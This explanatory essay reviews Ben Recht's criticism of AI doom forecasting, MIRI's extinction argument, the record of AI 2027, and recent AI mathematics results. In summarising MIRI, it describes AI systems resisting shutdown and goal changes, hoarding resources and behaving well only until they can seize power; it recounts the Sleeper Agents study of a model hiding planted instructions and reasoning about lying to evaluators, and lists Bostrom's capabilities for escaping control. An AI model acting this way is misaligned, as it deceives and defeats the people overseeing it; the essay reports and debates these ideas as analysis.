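# Ben Recht's arg min essays on AI hype, AGI and existential risk

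## Ben Recht, his blog and the view he argues against

Benjamin Recht is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. He works on optimization (the mathematics of finding the best option under constraints), machine learning, and control (the use of feedback to keep systems such as aircraft on course). On his Substack blog, *arg min*, he publishes notes on his lectures and criticism of the AI industry. Much of that criticism concerns the idea that AI companies will soon build a machine more capable than any person, and that the machine may then kill everyone. Recht thinks the forecasts behind this idea are not science and describe what the companies want to build. He worries more about the wealth and power those companies are gathering.

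In *The Irrational Decision* (2026), which Princeton University Press published in March, Recht describes how mathematicians in the 1940s set out to design computers that would act as ideal rational agents. They adopted a peculiar definition of rationality that treats every decision as a statistical question of risk. This standard spread from wartime research into economics and health care. Recht argues that it leaves out too much, because only humans can resolve questions that are fundamentally about politics or values. One of his examples is the cheapest diet that meets a person's nutritional needs, which consists of flour, navy beans, cabbage and evaporated milk. "You wouldn't call that a diet", he says in the BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can write down everything that makes food worth eating. He is similarly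 suspicious of attempts to quantify the risk that AI will end the world.

Recht is familiar with the field he criticizes. He co-wrote textbooks on optimization, with Stephen J. Wright, and on machine learning, with Moritz Hardt. He has friends at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and he opened *Fall Semester Announcements* (2026) by telling readers that he had not joined it.

His writing on the subject goes back to 2019, when he compiled a reading list of critical essays on AI for newcomers and new graduate students. In a 2025 post on AGI, which he quotes in *The Reverent in the Right* (2026), he wrote that the essays "hold up remarkably well". In autumn 2026 he taught a graduate seminar, "Forecasting: A Critical Retrospective", which covered predictions of the end of civilization alongside those of weather, earthquakes, the economy and elections. The class on doom fell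 in the week of Anthropic's stock-market listing, and he announced a "p(doom) week" on the blog to celebrate. *The Doom Franchise* (2026) came out on 17 November and *The Reverent in the Right* on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Recht ended the seminar on 4 December with *Beyond the Forecast* (2026), which concludes that planning for what might happen serves people better than putting numbers on it.

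### The vocabulary

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a proposed AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people can do. Definitions vary, and there is no agreed test for whether a system is AGI. *Superintelligence* is AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task.

People who expect AGI to turn into superintelligence usually have two mechanisms in mind. *Scaling* means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI improving AI, so that each generation speeds up the making of the next. With scaling alone, human engineers still do the research and the company buys more chips. Once AI does the research too, the number of engineers no longer limits the pace, and progress could feed on itself until the machine is vastly more intelligent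 than any human, which MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* calls an "intelligence explosion". Some forecasters put this close. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, said in November 2026 that it expected an AI able to match an AI lab's employee sometime in 2027, as Wennerberg (2026) recounts in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a future in which people survive but never again govern themselves would count. A person's *p(doom)* is their stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. People use the term loosely, however. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it as the probability of extinction alone, so a percentage given without a definition could have either meaning.

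The term was insiders' shorthand until September 2026. That month an Anthropic researcher quit, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes this as the moment these fears "broke containment". A colleague, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, then wrote on X that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream".

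### The argument in five steps

In his November posts, Recht criticizes *AI 2027* and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Their shared reasoning is easiest to follow in *The Problem*, an essay by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. The researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

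They first claim that human ability does not limit how capable AI can become. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training, without seeing any human games. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that a developer who wants a larger system can connect more chips, whereas the birth canal limited the size of the human head. With recursive self-improvement as well, AI seems unlikely to stall for long at the level of the best scientists.

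Go is an easy case for AI because the rules are complete, a program can play itself millions of times, and every game ends with a score. None of this holds for research in biology. The difference weakens the case that AI will pass through the human level *quickly*, but it does little to support the idea of a ceiling at that level, since nobody has given a reason why evolution should have stopped at the maximum.

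MIRI next discusses goal-oriented behaviour, by which it means only that a system "persistently modifies the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome". The system doesn't need feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish behaves this way. When an opponent blocks its plan, it finds another, and appeals to fairness don't make it play less hard. MIRI's deeper claim is that solving long problems and pursuing goals are nearly the same thing. Anything that can finish a large engineering project in a messy world has to keep finding ways around obstacles, and companies want AI that can finish large projects.

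The danger is that the obstacles to a system's goal can include a person who interferes, the off switch, and any attempt to change the goal, since a system with a new goal would stop serving the old one. More resources and influence also help with almost any goal. Stockfish never resists anyone who closes the program, because it represents only a chessboard. The argument requires a system that takes the people and switches around it into account when it plans, and that also persists when they are in its way.

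MIRI allows that all this would be welcome if the goals were good, so its argument depends mostly on the third step, that developers will very probably instil the wrong goals because they grow modern AI systems more than they design them. They write a learning algorithm, the algorithm adjusts a network to fit the data, and nobody can fully explain what the finished network does or why. MIRI divides the difficulty into two problems. *Outer alignment* is choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue. *Inner alignment*, which MIRI considers more fundamental, is getting any chosen goal into the system at all.

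An analogy with evolution supports the point. Natural selection optimized for the spread of genes, but humans ended up pursuing proxies for it. A taste for sugar and fat, for example, once led people to good food and now leads them to junk food. Training that rewards good behaviour might likewise produce a system that pursues a proxy for what its developers wanted, and the difference might show only once the system is powerful enough to act on it. The analogy is suggestive but imperfect, because developers constantly inspect and retrain their models, and evolution had no such oversight.

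MIRI replies that the retraining changes surface behaviour and that tests can't show whether a system's goals are good. A system with no real chance of taking power may behave well because it has good goals or because behaving well is the best strategy for now, and its behaviour would look the same either way. Developers would learn which it was only when the system had a real chance, and they might not get a second try. As early evidence, MIRI cites the "Sleeper Agents" experiments of January 2024, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model with secret instructions. The model kept them secret during evaluation and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie to its evaluators. Because the researchers planted the instructions themselves, the experiments are evidence about whether testing would expose a hidden goal, but they provide little evidence about how often ordinary training creates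 one.

The fourth step, that wrong goals would be lethal, requires no malice, just as builders can clear crabgrass from a construction site without hating it. A superintelligence might use up resources that people need to live, remove people because they could build a rival to it, or heat the planet past habitability with its own industry. Some economists' reasoning suggests a gentler outcome, since by the law of comparative advantage even a party that is better at everything gains from trade with a weaker one. MIRI answers that the law fails once the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading, and that people did not keep trading with horses after the car arrived.

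On whether such a system could win, MIRI asks the reader to picture, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. It says every week would bring two hundred years of scientific progress. That figure is too high by MIRI's own account, because it counts only thinking time. MIRI concedes a few lines later that faster thinking doesn't speed up the experiments themselves, much as a car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. MIRI expects a superintelligence to avoid much of the delay with careful simulation and with tiny machines or microbes that run experiments quickly. That may be right, but the speed of a takeover would then depend on how well those shortcuts work, which the two-hundred-year figure doesn't measure.

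The last step is policy. If the first four steps hold, it doesn't matter whether a company, a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence first. MIRI wants a worldwide halt until scientists agree that building it is safe. As a first measure, it asks governments to create an "off switch" by finding out who has the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and drawing up a chain of command for shutting that work down.

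### How far others agree

Many people take the risk seriously without accepting all of this. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living scientists in AI. Signing the statement does not commit anyone to a percentage, a date or a ban. Some of the people building the technology also want to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the need to "pace" frontier AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, as Ronacher (2026) notes in *P(doom)*.

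The numbers these people give range widely, partly because they are answers to different questions.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Period or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Over 90% | Human extinction | If governments make no aggressive policy response soon | MIRI |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI (2023) | 10% to 90% | Extinction-level catastrophe from superintelligence | None given | MIRI |
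| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI wiping out humanity | 20 years | MIRI |
| Geoffrey Hinton (April 2024) | Over 50% | "The existential threat" | None given | MIRI |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | Over 10% | AI killing all humans | Ten years | Shendruk |
| Buck Shlegeris, safety researcher (2026) | About 20% | Misaligned AI ending normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war | One year | Wennerberg |
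| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | Something bad happening | None given | Ronacher |

Shlegeris looks far more alarmed than Hubinger, with twice the probability in a tenth of the time, but Shlegeris's estimate would count a major war set off by AI and Hubinger's would not. MIRI's figure assumes that governments fail to act, while several of the others are unconditional. Leike's range is so wide that it mostly reflects uncertainty. Hinton appears twice, with very different numbers. The table shows that several well-informed people are worried, but averaging such different estimates would be a mistake.

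Other critics of the industry dismiss the whole subject. According to Wennerberg, the technology writer Paris Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products. Wennerberg thinks the researchers are sincere, and Recht also grants that the doomsayers believe what they say.

### Where Recht and this view part

Recht and MIRI both start from what the leading AI companies want to build. MIRI opens its essay with their stated goal of building AI that can do anything a human can do, and Recht writes that they "*want* to build a machine god" and that their desires should scare everyone. But MIRI offers its forecast of extinction as grounds for urgent policy, while Recht denies that forecasts of doom deserve that much trust. MIRI also thinks recent progress has brought human-level AI within reach. Recht calls coding agents "amazing technology" but sees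 in them a "Super Stack Overflow", after the website where programmers answer one another's questions. Among the harms, MIRI would put first the extinction that a future system might cause, and Recht would put first the power that the people trying to build it already have.

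## Are forecasts of AI doom science?

Recht thinks forecasts of AI doom are not science, and he makes most of his case in *The Doom Franchise*. He writes that people have always banded together to predict the apocalypse, but that the Bay Area's "millenarian death cult" differs in using computers, which lend a prediction "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations".

Recht compares forecasts of AI doom to the population scare of around 1970. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) then used a computer simulation, World3, to support similar fears. Both books relied on exponential growth, which looks harmless for a long time and then exceeds any fixed limit. Recht sees the same reasoning in AI forecasters' claim that machine intelligence is growing exponentially and that everyone will die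 if this continues.

### A precedent that has not failed yet

Ehrlich was wrong about the 1970s, but World3's makers expected decline later. According to Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021), they thought that if the world kept pursuing economic growth, food production, industrial output and finally population would fall during the twenty-first century. Turner checked the model against real data in 2008 and again in 2012, and both times the original "standard run", which ends in collapse, fitted best, according to the review in Nebel's *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023). Herrington compared four scenarios from a later version of the model with the data. The best fits were a scenario with larger natural resources, which ends in a sharp decline, and one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a moderate decline. The standard run came third and a scenario in which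 society deliberately stabilizes itself came last, though all four tracked the data fairly closely.

So Recht has grouped a failed prophecy with a model whose main forecast it is too early to judge. But the checks don't vindicate World3 either. In a summary for the Club of Rome, which commissioned the original book, Herrington notes that for several variables the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020. Decades of good fit therefore could not show whether a sharp collapse or a moderate decline would follow.

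*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has the same structure, with two endings built on roughly the same premises. In one, the companies race and AI kills humanity, and in the other, they slow down and things go better. The endings diverge in late 2027, so anything the scenario got right about 2025 and 2026 fits both equally well.

Recht extends the comparison to climate activists, who also warn of exponentials and tipping points, though he is more sympathetic to them. This weakens his argument, because global warming is real, and good forecasts are distinguished from bad ones by the evidence behind their models, not by their rhetoric. Climate models rest on physics and, as Recht says, centuries of climate evidence. Nobody has anything comparable for machines more capable than people.

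### Numbers in politics

Recht next borrows from two scholars of science policy. Sheila Jasanoff uses the phrase "technologies of hubris" for risk assessments, cost-benefit analyses and forecasts that promise control over uncertainty by putting numbers on it. She complains that once experts have made a decision technical, the people it affects have no standing to object, and neither does anyone whose expertise doesn't count as scientific, an exclusion Recht calls illiberal.

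That is a reasonable worry about p(doom), but a number can be right even if people use it to shut others out of a debate. Jasanoff's argument is mainly about how a society should use forecasts, rather than whether they are accurate. Kokotajlo and colleagues did at least invite readers to "debate and counter" their scenario, and they planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives.

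Daniel Sarewitz goes further and argues that science is badly suited to settling political disputes, because research tends to increase uncertainty. Recht explains this using the philosopher Michael Strevens's "iron rule", which requires scientists to settle disagreements with new experiments. The data give them new things to argue about, and nobody has to give up the values that started the quarrel. In politics this can go on until powerful people set the science aside and decide for themselves.

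One quarrel about AI is much like this. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) recalls a debate from 2022, when language models had trouble adding one trophy to two. Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said that larger models would manage it, and Pinker, a psychologist, guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander and Pinker still disagree about superintelligence. Sarewitz would expect that, but the evidence did settle whether larger models would learn arithmetic.

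### Forecasts as design documents

Recht argues that engineering differs from science because engineers with enough money and authority can make the world match their plans. Investors are giving AI companies trillions of dollars, and he regards the forecasts as those companies' KPIs, the targets a firm measures itself against. He says the scenarios in *AI 2027* come from conversations with engineers and from speeches by executives and venture capitalists, and he writes, "They are design documents, not forecasts." A tower that goes up as drawn isn't evidence that its developer can predict the future, and the same would apply to these scenarios if they came true.

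Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their work differently, saying that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. Their sources include trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, and experience at OpenAI. Both descriptions can be true, since one way to predict what a company will build is to find out what it plans to build.

There is some evidence that this works. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, and the public both expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

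Kokotajlo's own history fits Recht's account less well. An earlier scenario of his, *What 2026 Looks Like*, could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the four years after he wrote it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. OpenAI hired him only afterwards, so he did not get it from inside the company. (Astral Codex Ten is Alexander's blog, so this is a colleague's verdict.)

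In *The Reverent in the Right*, Recht traces the design back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Chapter 6 of that book lists six capabilities that a rogue AI would need in order to escape control:

1. Intelligence amplification, or making itself smarter
2. Strategizing
3. Social manipulation
4. Hacking
5. Technology research
6. Economic productivity

Bostrom expected recursive self-improvement to produce them. Recht says Anthropic tells the public it is building a machine to check exactly these boxes, and he calls *AI 2027* "Bostrom fan fiction". He quotes the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who thought AI believers in Silicon Valley were themselves working from this "quasi-sociopathic checklist".

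Recht contrasts forecasters, who predict an outcome and preferably a date, with critics such as Cegłowski, who offer a *diagnosis* by identifying a cause already at work and saying where it leads if nobody treats it. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, for instance, diagnosed the fear of an AI god as a deflection from engineers' unease about concentrated power and capitalism's drive for growth. Recht complains that people credit forecasters with "secret sorcery" when a prediction comes true, but call critics haters when they correctly point out where an imbalance of power will lead. He adds that ignoring the diagnosis makes the prediction self-fulfilling.

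An undated diagnosis is hard to prove wrong. Recht concedes that none of the critics on his reading list would have expected automated coding to work so well, yet he still counts their critiques as valid. A forecaster would have had to record that as a miss. Recht could answer that the critics were writing about the motives of the people who build AI, and they may well have been right about those. But being right about motives is little evidence of being right about what the machines will be able to do.

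### Prediction without understanding

Recht would not defer to the forecasters even if their record were excellent. *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (2026) opens with Augustine's warning against mathematicians whose predictions come true. (Mitch Roddenberry, a reader, commented that "astrologer" would be a fairer translation.) Someone who understands a system can usually predict it for a while, but Recht says mathematics proves that someone can also predict a system without understanding it. In *Predictive Models Are Never Clean* (2026), he complains that in forecasting culture, forecasters show their scores first and people take a good score as a sign of understanding.

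The proof uses *defensive forecasting*, a method that Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer proposed in 2005. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) introduces it with a series of yes-or-no events. If the event is rain, a wet day counts as 1 and a dry day as 0. The forecaster wants the average forecast to match the share of wet days, and keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast. If the total is positive, the forecasts have been too low, so the next forecast is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

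| Day | Total before | Forecast | Outcome | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total always stays between −1 and 1. When it is 0, the forecast is 0, so rain raises the total to 1 and a dry day doesn't change it. When it is 1, the forecast is 1, so rain doesn't change it and a dry day returns it to 0. The gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency of rain is the total divided by the number of days, so after 100 days it is at most one percentage point. This holds for any sequence of weather, even one chosen by an adversary who sees each forecast first. The rule uses no meteorology and only repeats the previous day's weather.

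More elaborate versions pass harder tests. Perdomo and Recht derive calibrated forecasts, meaning that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. They also describe a plainly absurd method for setting a level each day that rainfall will stay below 90% of the time. It achieves the 90% without using any rainfall data, by setting the level to the highest possible value on about nine days in ten and the lowest on the rest.

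Recht thinks superforecasting is not so different. Superforecasters find similar past events, work out how often the outcome occurred, adjust that figure slightly for recent news, and check their calibration. He calls this "algorithmic bookkeeping" and says a program could do it.

The theorem is correct, but it supports less than Recht concludes from it. Matching an average is a very weak test. The forecasts in the table were wrong on four days out of five, although both averages came to 60%. If wet and dry days alternated, starting with a wet one, the rule would be wrong every day. The *Brier score* measures such errors as the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The table's forecasts score 0.8 and those for alternating days score 1. Saying "50%" every day would score 0.25.

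Recht claims that forecasters can game scores of this kind too. He and Perdomo prove that a defensive forecaster who hears the advice of *N* experts will, after *T* rounds, have a Brier score at most ln(*N*)/(2*T*) worse than the best expert's. With ten experts and 100 rounds, that is about 0.012. The method will therefore do nearly as well as a good expert if there is one among the ten, but it may do badly if they all do. Any understanding behind the forecasts comes from the experts. Perdomo and Recht write that the predictions are "only as good as the baseline they are compared to".

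The method also needs a lot of feedback. With ten experts and a single round, the same formula gives 1.15, which is more than the worst possible score, so the guarantee is empty. A forecast of extinction wouldn't get even one round of feedback if it came true, because nobody would be left to score it. If the catastrophe doesn't come, a forecaster who said 90% can reply that there was always a 10% chance of survival. In *Qualitative Forecasts* (2026), Recht makes a similar complaint about probabilistic models in general, that their makers can argue afterwards that any outcome fell within the predicted uncertainty. Defensive forecasting therefore can't produce a p(doom), and no track record can validate one. People who cite a superforecaster's record in support of an extinction estimate are relying on success at questions that get answered every few months.

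Recht calls the wider problem "metrical determinism". The choice of question and scoring rule determines the best forecasting method, so that choice is the one worth arguing about. Johan Ugander, commenting on Recht's retrospective on the seminar, compared this to "wicked problems", which nobody can state cleanly apart from their solutions. The p(doom) estimates are a fair example, since they answer different questions.

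### The record of *AI 2027*

Defensive forecasting can't explain how accurate *AI 2027* has been, because the method needs each outcome before it can make the next forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues fixed their predictions in April 2025, some of them years ahead. If the predictions held up, the forecasters must have known something, even if only what the companies were planning.

The AI Futures Project graded the first year of its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It compared actual progress on each quantity with the scenario and estimated that, overall, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure averages over categories to avoid overweighting computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. A plain average over all 15 gives 75%. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5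 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). At that rate, an event that the scenario placed a year after publication would have taken 13 to 17 months.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
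| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | AI Futures Project |
| Largest AI company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Todd |
| Stock market in 2026 | Up 30% | Did not come true | Recht |

Recht calls the predictions "a decidedly mixed bag", which is fair if they are judged one by one. He also says that many had already happened when the document came out. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this for one passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification. It grades the passage as an easy prediction that was "already true at the time we published".

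Recht grants that coding is the big success. He replies that automating it was in Anthropic's 2021 pitch to investors, and so was "part of the plan from the get-go". Yet he also says that OpenAI's staff in 2016 plainly did not expect it to work so well. Many technology companies' plans fail, so this one's success depended on the technology as well as the company's intentions, and *AI 2027* got it broadly right.

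Self-grading deserves some suspicion. Todd, who is outside the project, ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, but he takes the 70–90% figure from its authors, so only his revenue comparison is a separate check. His evidence about other forecasters is more informative. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the Navier–Stokes class, and AI did so in September 2026.

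METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. The result surprised them, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their quantitative model had given it less than a 4% chance. They now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have automated researchers it would choose over the best human team in the world, unless developers deliberately slow down.

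The story held up better than the mathematics that was meant to make it more precise. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August it moved again, to November 2027. Revising a forecast as evidence comes in is good practice, and the forecasters publish their revisions. But a date that can move by more than a year within months is too uncertain to plan around. Recht joked about this at the end of his seminar, writing that he will teach it again some time after 2027 and that "by then, everyone will have updated their timelines".

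### A plan with money behind it

If Recht is right that *AI 2027* is a design document, it isn't obvious that anyone should feel safer, because a design backed by trillions of dollars is a better reason to expect the outcome than an outsider's guess. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic describes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of its business plan, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this, and it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing. It also warns investors of "existential risks to humanity", as DMNews reported in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Bostrom listed his six capabilities as a warning, and they are no less dangerous if someone is now deliberately acquiring them.

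Recht accepts much of this, since he too finds the companies' desires frightening. Talking about plans lets him stress that people can refuse them, rather than wait for them as they would for a prophecy to come true. He finds forecasters passive, and says the most dedicated of them seem to think the best they can do is place bets or write open letters.

This description is unfair to Lifland and colleagues. The dates in *AI 2027* assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. *AI 2027* also resembles what Recht recommends in *Qualitative Forecasts*. He prefers telling stories about what could go wrong to relying only on probabilities, and observes that nobody can assign a probability to a story they couldn't envision. He calls these stories "reference narratives", a term he takes from the economists John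 Kay and Mervyn King. Without its dates, *AI 2027* is a detailed story about a failure, written early enough for people to prepare.

A larger gap in the design-document argument is that it can't explain the catastrophe in the way it explains why forecasts of *capability* come true. The companies want those capabilities and are paying for them, but nobody is aiming for extinction. Recht writes that the technologists want their machine god to rule the Earth, "either by killing us all or making us pets", but he cites no plan to do either, and in the race ending of *AI 2027* people die because the company has lost control of its AI. Whether that would happen depends on MIRI's argument that developers will instil the wrong goals, which neither *The Doom Franchise* nor *The Reverent in the Right* addresses.

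## Do language models point towards AGI?

MIRI's argument depends on a machine that can outdo people at nearly everything. Many forecasters expect one to develop from language models, which are trained to predict text and then trained further on tasks. Recht treats this expectation as evidence about the people who hold it. In his 2025 post on AGI, he writes that the "AGI god" shares the values of Silicon Valley's founders, funders and engineers. As he describes it, this god gathers resources, never stops optimizing, and blindly maximizes "reward". He thinks these people believe they are building a more powerful version of themselves.

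The critics on Recht's 2019 reading list had made similar points. Ted Chiang describes the idea of an AI god as a deflection. Maciej Cegłowski calls superintelligence "the idea that eats smart people", because it seems to follow from a few modest assumptions. Stephanie Dick describes how people have redefined intelligence as their technology changed, and David Leslie accuses the AI safety movement of fear-mongering in the language of science.

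Recht says that all four wrote before GPT-2, when there were no large language models. This is true of Cegłowski's talk (2016) and Chiang's essay (2017), but OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and Dick's essay came out that July and Leslie's that October. The error hardly matters, since all four wrote at least three years before ChatGPT.

Cegłowski's talk is the most useful of the four here, because it lists what the case for superintelligence assumes. According to Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of the talk, there are six premises:

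1. Thinking minds exist.
2. Brains are ordinary matter, which we could in principle copy.
3. Minds much better than ours are possible.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at a computer's speed.
6. It would want to improve itself.

Cegłowski mocks the sixth premise as the "most unabashedly American". It has turned out to be unnecessary, because Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, which could work whether or not the AI wants anything. On the third premise, he says nobody knows how far above human intelligence the limit lies. He contrasts this with Los Alamos, where physicists understood nuclear reactions well enough to rule out that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody understands intelligence that well, which is a reason to distrust both confident predictions of an intelligence explosion and confident dismissals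 of one.

### Mathematics as a final exam

Mathematics has been the hardest test for sceptics. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, recalls that three years earlier AI systems couldn't reliably add two numbers. By 2025 they were scoring at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In September 2026 OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

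Recht responded on 18 September with *Applied Pure Mathematics* (2026). He writes that he learned nothing about fluids from the solution, although the Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether the equations' solutions can break down, and engineers have simulated fluids for decades without knowing the answer. Recht compares this with his own early field, compressed sensing, which studies how to recover an image from far fewer measurements than it seems to need. The mathematics helped speed up MRI scans, even though its theorems relied on assumptions nobody could verify. But it also created puzzles with little connection to the original problem, and researchers wrote dozens of papers solving them. He calls this "open problem culture" and considers it corrosive.

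Recht admits, however, that the jump from the IMO to the Millennium problems was "much shorter than I expected". He thinks this is because mathematicians have always trained *people* to "benchmaxx", or maximize test scores, from school exams to the Olympiad and beyond. A computer trained on the same tests ends up passing them, and he suggests that the Millennium problems are "humanity's final math exam".

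This is a good joke but a weak reason to be less impressed. "Benchmaxxing" is normally an insult for training that raises a score without improving much else. An Olympiad problem has a known answer that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours, whereas nobody had solved Navier–Stokes. If practice on Olympiad problems helps a machine with problems like Navier–Stokes, the machine has learned something general, at least within mathematics.

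Later results are even harder to describe as exam technique. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the announcement was four pages long and the formal proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

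Four days later OpenAI settled how quickly anyone can multiply large matrices, which are square grids of numbers. For two grids with *n* rows each, the work grows roughly as *n* to the power ω. The school method gives a power of 3, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen got it down to about 2.81. Many computer scientists were extremely confident that the true value was 2, but OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most surprised by the half of the proof that rules out anything faster. He had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in his field.

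OpenAI also found a way to multiply whole numbers in fewer than *n* log *n* steps, where *n* is their length in binary digits. Experts widely believed this was impossible. Harvey (2026) remarks in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that most of the other results in the same release "were at least supposed to be true". Recht's "Super Stack Overflow" suggests a machine that looks up what people already know, which doesn't fit a system that finds answers experts thought were wrong.

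Recht's claim that mathematics is more than proving things still stands. Harvey says AI is far better than any human at mathematical research, or "at least the part that involves 'solving hard problems'". Litt fears that human understanding could stall even as machines become superhuman at mathematics, and thinks this will plausibly happen if universities don't adapt. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that mathematicians should stop asking what will happen to their subject and start deciding what they want to happen. Recht would agree, since he points out that a problem confers status only because enough mathematicians have decided it is worth solving.

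This is a good defence of mathematicians, but it is little help in predicting what machines will be able to do. Recht writes that the other talents a great mathematician needs are "ineffable" and "certainly aren't benchmarkable". If so, no test result could show whether an AI has them. Language models are nearing the top scores on the benchmarks that do exist. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The rise weakens any claim that language models can't do hard mathematics, but it doesn't show how well they would do on work that nobody knows how to score.

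Nobody fully understands why the models succeed, either. They usually write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* that the reasons this helps "still remain largely unclear". The steps can look like human reasoning without doing the same job. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a model that was trained only on correct reasoning but sometimes gave invalid steps alongside a right answer. In a 2024 experiment, strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. So a chain of thought that reads well is poor evidence that a model thinks as people do. But a Lean proof is correct however the model found it, and correctness matters more to the question of capability.

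### Algorithms nobody can run

Recht has a better argument against the excitement over AI's new algorithms. *Galactus the Devourer* (30 October 2026) discusses OpenAI's new method for *satisfiability*, the task of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables makes a logical formula true. Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred variables. OpenAI's method is "subexponential", meaning that the exponent in its running time still grows with *n* but becomes an ever smaller fraction of it. People on Twitter called this the biggest moment in theoretical computer science in 50 years.

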